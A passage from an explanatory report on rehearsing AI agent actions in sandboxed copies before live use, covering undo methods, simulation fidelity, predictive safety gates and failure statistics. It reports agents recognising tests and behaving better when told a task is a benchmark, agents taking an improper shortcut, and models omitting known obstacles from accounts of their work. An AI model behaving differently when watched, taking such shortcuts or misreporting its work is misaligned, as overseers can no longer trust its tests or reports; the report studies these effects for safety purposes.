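In their file experiments, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of removing an agent's edit, with and without a later edit by someone else. Each result was the same in all four versions of the file:

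| Later edit by someone else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| In another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left alone for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | File left alone for a person to decide | File left alone for a person to decide |

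In a database, a conditional command used saved copies of the old values to reverse the agent's change, even after someone had edited another row. When someone had edited the same row, the command matched nothing and left the newer value in place. In git, a command that removes the latest commit from the history removed a colleague's later commit instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

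These were small, constructed tests in which people edited one after another, so they don't cover simultaneous edits. But they support reversing the write-offs row by row. The promotion record contains each invoice's old status, so the software can restore it wherever the invoice hasn't changed since the write-off. A person then handles the invoices that have changed.

### Effects with no recovery route

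Effects in class R4, such as disclosing a customer's address or deleting a unique record that has no backup, cannot be reversed or compensated for. Neither can anything outsiders have already done in response to a change. Chen puts actions that bind outsiders in a separate class because a program cannot cancel an obligation to someone else on its own, whatever its budget.

The retailer can only protect against these effects before the call. It can withhold the tool, set the wording of a message in advance, hold the message until the other steps have succeeded, and check the approval at the moment of sending. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that when an irreversible step goes wrong, the system must give the user a decision because it cannot roll the step back.

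The write-offs could include such a step if the software automatically tells each café that it no longer owes anything. In that case, the retailer should hold the messages until it has checked the whole batch. It can restore an invoice's status later, but a café that has been told in writing that it owes nothing may reasonably refuse to pay.

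## How well does a rehearsal predict what happens in production?

Suppose the refund agent rehearses 300 complaints without a harmful mistake. That result predicts how the agent will perform in production only if the copied systems respond as the live ones would and the agent behaves the same way in both. The retailer also has to act on rehearsal results, for example by blocking an action that went wrong in the copy, and doing so may prevent less harm than expected.

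### Does the copy respond as production would?

Robotics engineers have long studied why machines that work in simulation fail in the real world. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) applies their approach to AI agents and divides the gap into four parts: what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment changes in response, and how testers score the result. A refund rehearsal could differ from production in any of them. For example, the masked customer notes might be tidier than real ones, or the test payment service might complete a refund that would stay pending in production.

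Developers can supply the responses to an agent's tool calls in three ways, according to *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025). They can call the real services, have a language model make up each response, or run a program that acts on stored data. The retailer's database branches and stand-in services use the third method. A language model takes less work to set up because it needs little more than a description of each tool. *CM2* (2026) credits ToolEmu, an early simulator that used a language model, with showing that made-up responses can reveal risky behaviour. Plausible responses are often enough for that purpose because testers mainly want to see what the agent tries to do, but a supervisor who is about to write off 312 invoices needs the rehearsal to return correct ones.

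#### Running an action or guessing its outcome

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for programming agents in *SWE-World*. To train agents without building a working copy of every software project, they used a simple sandbox that only reads, searches and edits files. When the agent wants to run the project's code, a language model predicts what the program would have printed.

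There were two reasons to run the file operations for real instead of having a language model predict their results. The model might invent files or their contents, which could badly mislead the agent, and file operations need so little computing power that predicting them would save nothing. Both reasons also apply to looking up an order in a database branch.

The same agent then worked on 500 real software problems with different sources of feedback. It solved 68.4% when its code was actually run, 60.2% with feedback from the best of four predicting models, and 55.2% with the worst. Another model predicted whether finished fixes would pass the project's tests, and its predictions were right 77% of the time. Of the fixes it predicted would pass, 22% failed. The predicting models had an advantage that no retailer could give them, because they had access to the correct fix, which was hidden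 from the agent.

These predictions were still good enough for training. Agents that learned from 5,700 simulated sessions solved 52.2% of the problems, compared with 51.4% for agents that learned from the same number of real ones. Scattered errors do less harm in training than in a rehearsal, where the supervisor has to decide about one particular change.

Errors may also build up over a long task. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests language models on 400 predictions from 167 environments, cites earlier research in which accuracy fell as the number of connected changes grew. A small example is a refund that changes an order, a payment record and a stock count.

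A program that executes actions can also behave differently from the tool it copies, so somebody has to compare the two. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked copies of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions with the real tools. Half of those interactions had failed. The researchers first restored the data to its state at the time of each recording, so any difference had to come from the copy. On two measures of text similarity, the copies scored about three times as high as a baseline simulation, which gave generic error messages where Lark gives specific codes. But 50 recordings average fewer than four per tool, so this check could easily miss a rare response. StrongDM similarly compares its clones with live services.

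#### Simulated customers

The refund agent also needs customers to answer its questions, and language models are poor substitutes for people in that role. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who played the customer in simulated retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

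*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave the agents higher ratings. A retailer that tests its agent only on simulated customers like these will probably overestimate how well it handles angry ones. Using real messages from past complaints would help, but those messages won't include answers to new questions the agent asks.

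The retailer can therefore put more trust in a rehearsal's list of changed rows than in its picture of how customers will respond.

### Does the agent behave the same way in both?

An agent's behaviour varies by chance from run to run, but it may also differ systematically between rehearsal and production if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Agents can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as some of Anthropic's models have done.

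OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of its GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, although recognising a test does not prove that a model acts differently in it. Mowshowitz, a commentator, expects future Astra models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. That forecast may be wrong, but it would be unwise to plan a rehearsal on the assumption that the agent cannot tell it is being tested.

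*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable worked on a task that offered an improper shortcut. In some runs, the prompt included a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
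|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The post calls this very tentative work done over a couple of days, and the comparison covers a single, rather artificial task. The result still fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's stated purpose affects an agent's behaviour, since the added line named what the benchmark measured. But their models behaved worse in tests, whereas Fable 5.2 behaved better when it read the line. A retailer therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming its agent is always a little worse in production. The two Fable versions also reacted so differently that a new model version needs its own rehearsals.

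A clean rehearsal shows that the agent can do the work without harm under conditions it may have recognised as a test, but not how often it will cause harm in production. The retailer could use identical instructions in both environments, without mentioning a rehearsal or its purpose. But it cannot make the environments indistinguishable, because the invented addresses and test keys that protect real customers might also reveal the rehearsal to the agent.

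Another approach is to make the tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's programming agent. But OpenAI added a clarification on 9 September that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The retailer can check its own rehearsals after launch by comparing how often the agent requests a refund or edits a note in each environment. A rise in refund requests from 20% of complaints in rehearsal to 35% of similar complaints in production would show that something has changed.

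The GPT-6.2 card also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. An agent might fail to open one of two payment records and still report a successful rehearsal. That is another reason to judge a rehearsal by the list of differences and the log of tool calls.

### Does acting on the result reduce harm?

Some systems already test an agent's plan before running it, though often for purposes other than safety. To make tool calls more accurate, *Gecko* (2026) lets a model try sequences of them in a simulation, then uses a plan that succeeded there to guide the real run. A plan can complete the user's task and still do harm along the way, so better task scores would not show whether the plans are safe.

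Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, addressed that question in November. In their main tests, a language model predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. They compared three arrangements:

- **No prediction:** the agent acts as usual.
- **Optional advice:** the agent may ask for a prediction and may ignore it.
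- **Gate:** software gets a prediction for each action that qualifies for checking. It blocks risky actions and asks the agent to revise them.

Four models worked on office tasks and simulated household tasks. For the office tasks, a safety score from 0 to 100 measured how well the agent followed rules about tools, resources and information. A separate score measured task completion.

Optional advice made little difference to office safety. The score fell for two models and rose for two, with changes ranging from -3.4 to +2.6 points. Agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of the tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the advice corrected an unsafe action at most 20% of the time.

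The gate improved the office safety score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but task completion fell for three of them, by as much as 8.4 points. Results on the household tasks were mixed. With the gate, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The gate also used about six times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, on the office tasks.

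#### Why the predictions fell short

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models' predictions against recorded runs. A model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky actions, which happens easily when most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a program that calls everything safe is 95% accurate but misses all five. Several models also became worse at spotting risks when they had to predict further ahead than the next action.

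The researchers then tested whether agents used the content of the predictions. In one test, they replaced each explanation with unrelated text but kept the verdict on whether the action was risky. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that safety can improve without the agent understanding the prediction. That seems right, but the gate still had the original verdict, so blocking actions may have provided much of the protection by itself.

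With the verdicts reversed as well, Qwen's safety score reached 90.1 and its task completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that finishes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule, so evaluating a safety check requires both scores.

#### Replacing the prediction with a real run

In the test closest to the retailer's rehearsal, the software made a separate copy of the current state, executed the proposed action there and checked the outcome against the safety rules, so it did not have to guess the outcome. The live environment changed only if the gate then allowed the action. Each cell in the table gives the safety score, then the task completion score, for the office tasks.

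| Model | No prediction | Gate with predicted outcome | Gate with executed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Executing the action in a copy produced higher safety scores than no prediction for all three models, by 7.9 to 12.9 points. This is the best evidence here that a rehearsal can reduce harm. But execution was clearly better than a prediction only for Gemini, by about 10 points. Qwen and GLM scored less than a point lower with execution than with a prediction. That difference could easily be chance, since the three baselines Zhao and colleagues report for Qwen without predictions range from 76.8 to 78.8. Qwen and GLM also completed less of their work with execution than without a gate.

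None of the models came close to a perfect safety score, even though the check used a real outcome. Zhao and colleagues point out that the check verifies one action at a time, and later decisions can still lead to a violation. It also finds only violations its rules cover. If no rule mentions duplicate refunds, the check will not flag one executed in a copy.

The retailer rehearses a whole complaint before anything goes live, so its comparison program can catch combinations of steps that a check on single actions would miss. This study did not test whole-task rehearsals, so it supports them only indirectly.

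Some recorded runs show how a clean check can mislead. In one, an agent filed a compliance report after receiving a predicted risk of zero, but the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. In another, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first. The strip could not be switched off, but when the agent proposed pouring again, the gate allowed it.

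#### An untested sandbox for security responses

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, September 2026) proposes a rehearsal step for a system that investigates suspicious logins on a company network and recommends a response. A hasty response can itself do damage, for example by disconnecting the only server that lets other computers find each other by name. Before any response takes effect, a "Response Sandbox" tries it on a simplified copy of the network, looks for failures that would spread, and attaches a report to the incident record.

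The idea is sensible, but Vallabhaneni and colleagues did not measure its benefit. They measured how fast the system loads data, raises an alert and reaches a recommendation, and how well it detects intruders. The median time to reach a recommendation was 6.3 seconds, which covers six stages, none of them a sandbox run. They do not report how many outages the sandbox prevented or how many good responses it wrongly stopped.

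### What 300 clean rehearsals show

Even with a perfect copy and an agent that behaves identically in both environments, rare failures are hard to find. Suppose the agent takes a harmful action in 1 run in 1,000. Each rehearsal then has a 99.9% chance of being clean. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 300 are clean is:

*0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74*

So the retailer would see 300 clean rehearsals about 74% of the time despite the fault. At 200 complaints a day, the agent would then cause harm about once every five days.

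Conversely, after *n* independent runs with no failures, failure rates up to about 3 ÷ *n* remain plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Clean rehearsals | Chance of seeing no failure if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | About 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 37% | About 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 5% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | About 1 in 3,300 |

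Repeating the same few cases helps less than one would expect from these numbers. If 1 complaint in 1,000 has a feature that always makes the agent fail, rehearsing 30 complaints ten times each gives 300 runs but only 30 chances to include that feature. The retailer would miss it 97% of the time.

Deliberately choosing difficult cases helps a great deal. If the agent fails on one in ten complaints from customers with two accounts, and those complaints make up 1% of the total, the overall failure rate is again 1 in 1,000. A random set of 300 complaints would include only about three from such customers, but rehearsing 30 of them would give the retailer a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. This works only for problems that somebody suspects. The PocketOS accident began with a credential mismatch during a routine task, which few people would have thought to rehearse.

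The evidence would be weaker still if the agent recognized that it was being tested. If it were five times less likely to cause harm in rehearsal than in production, roughly the difference that the added line made for Fable 5.2, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in production would correspond to 1 in 5,000 in rehearsal. The retailer would then see 300 clean runs about 94% of the time.

A successful rehearsal is therefore a poor reason to give the agent a broad live credential. Rehearsal can reduce how often mistakes reach production, but it does not limit the damage each remaining mistake can do. After 300 clean runs, a failure rate of 1 in 100 is still plausible, which would mean two harmful actions a day if the agent handles 200 complaints daily. If both were mistaken refunds and the credential capped each refund at $30, the retailer would lose up to $60 that day. With an unlimited payment key,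 two refunds mistakenly issued for $6,000 instead of $60 would cost it $12,000.
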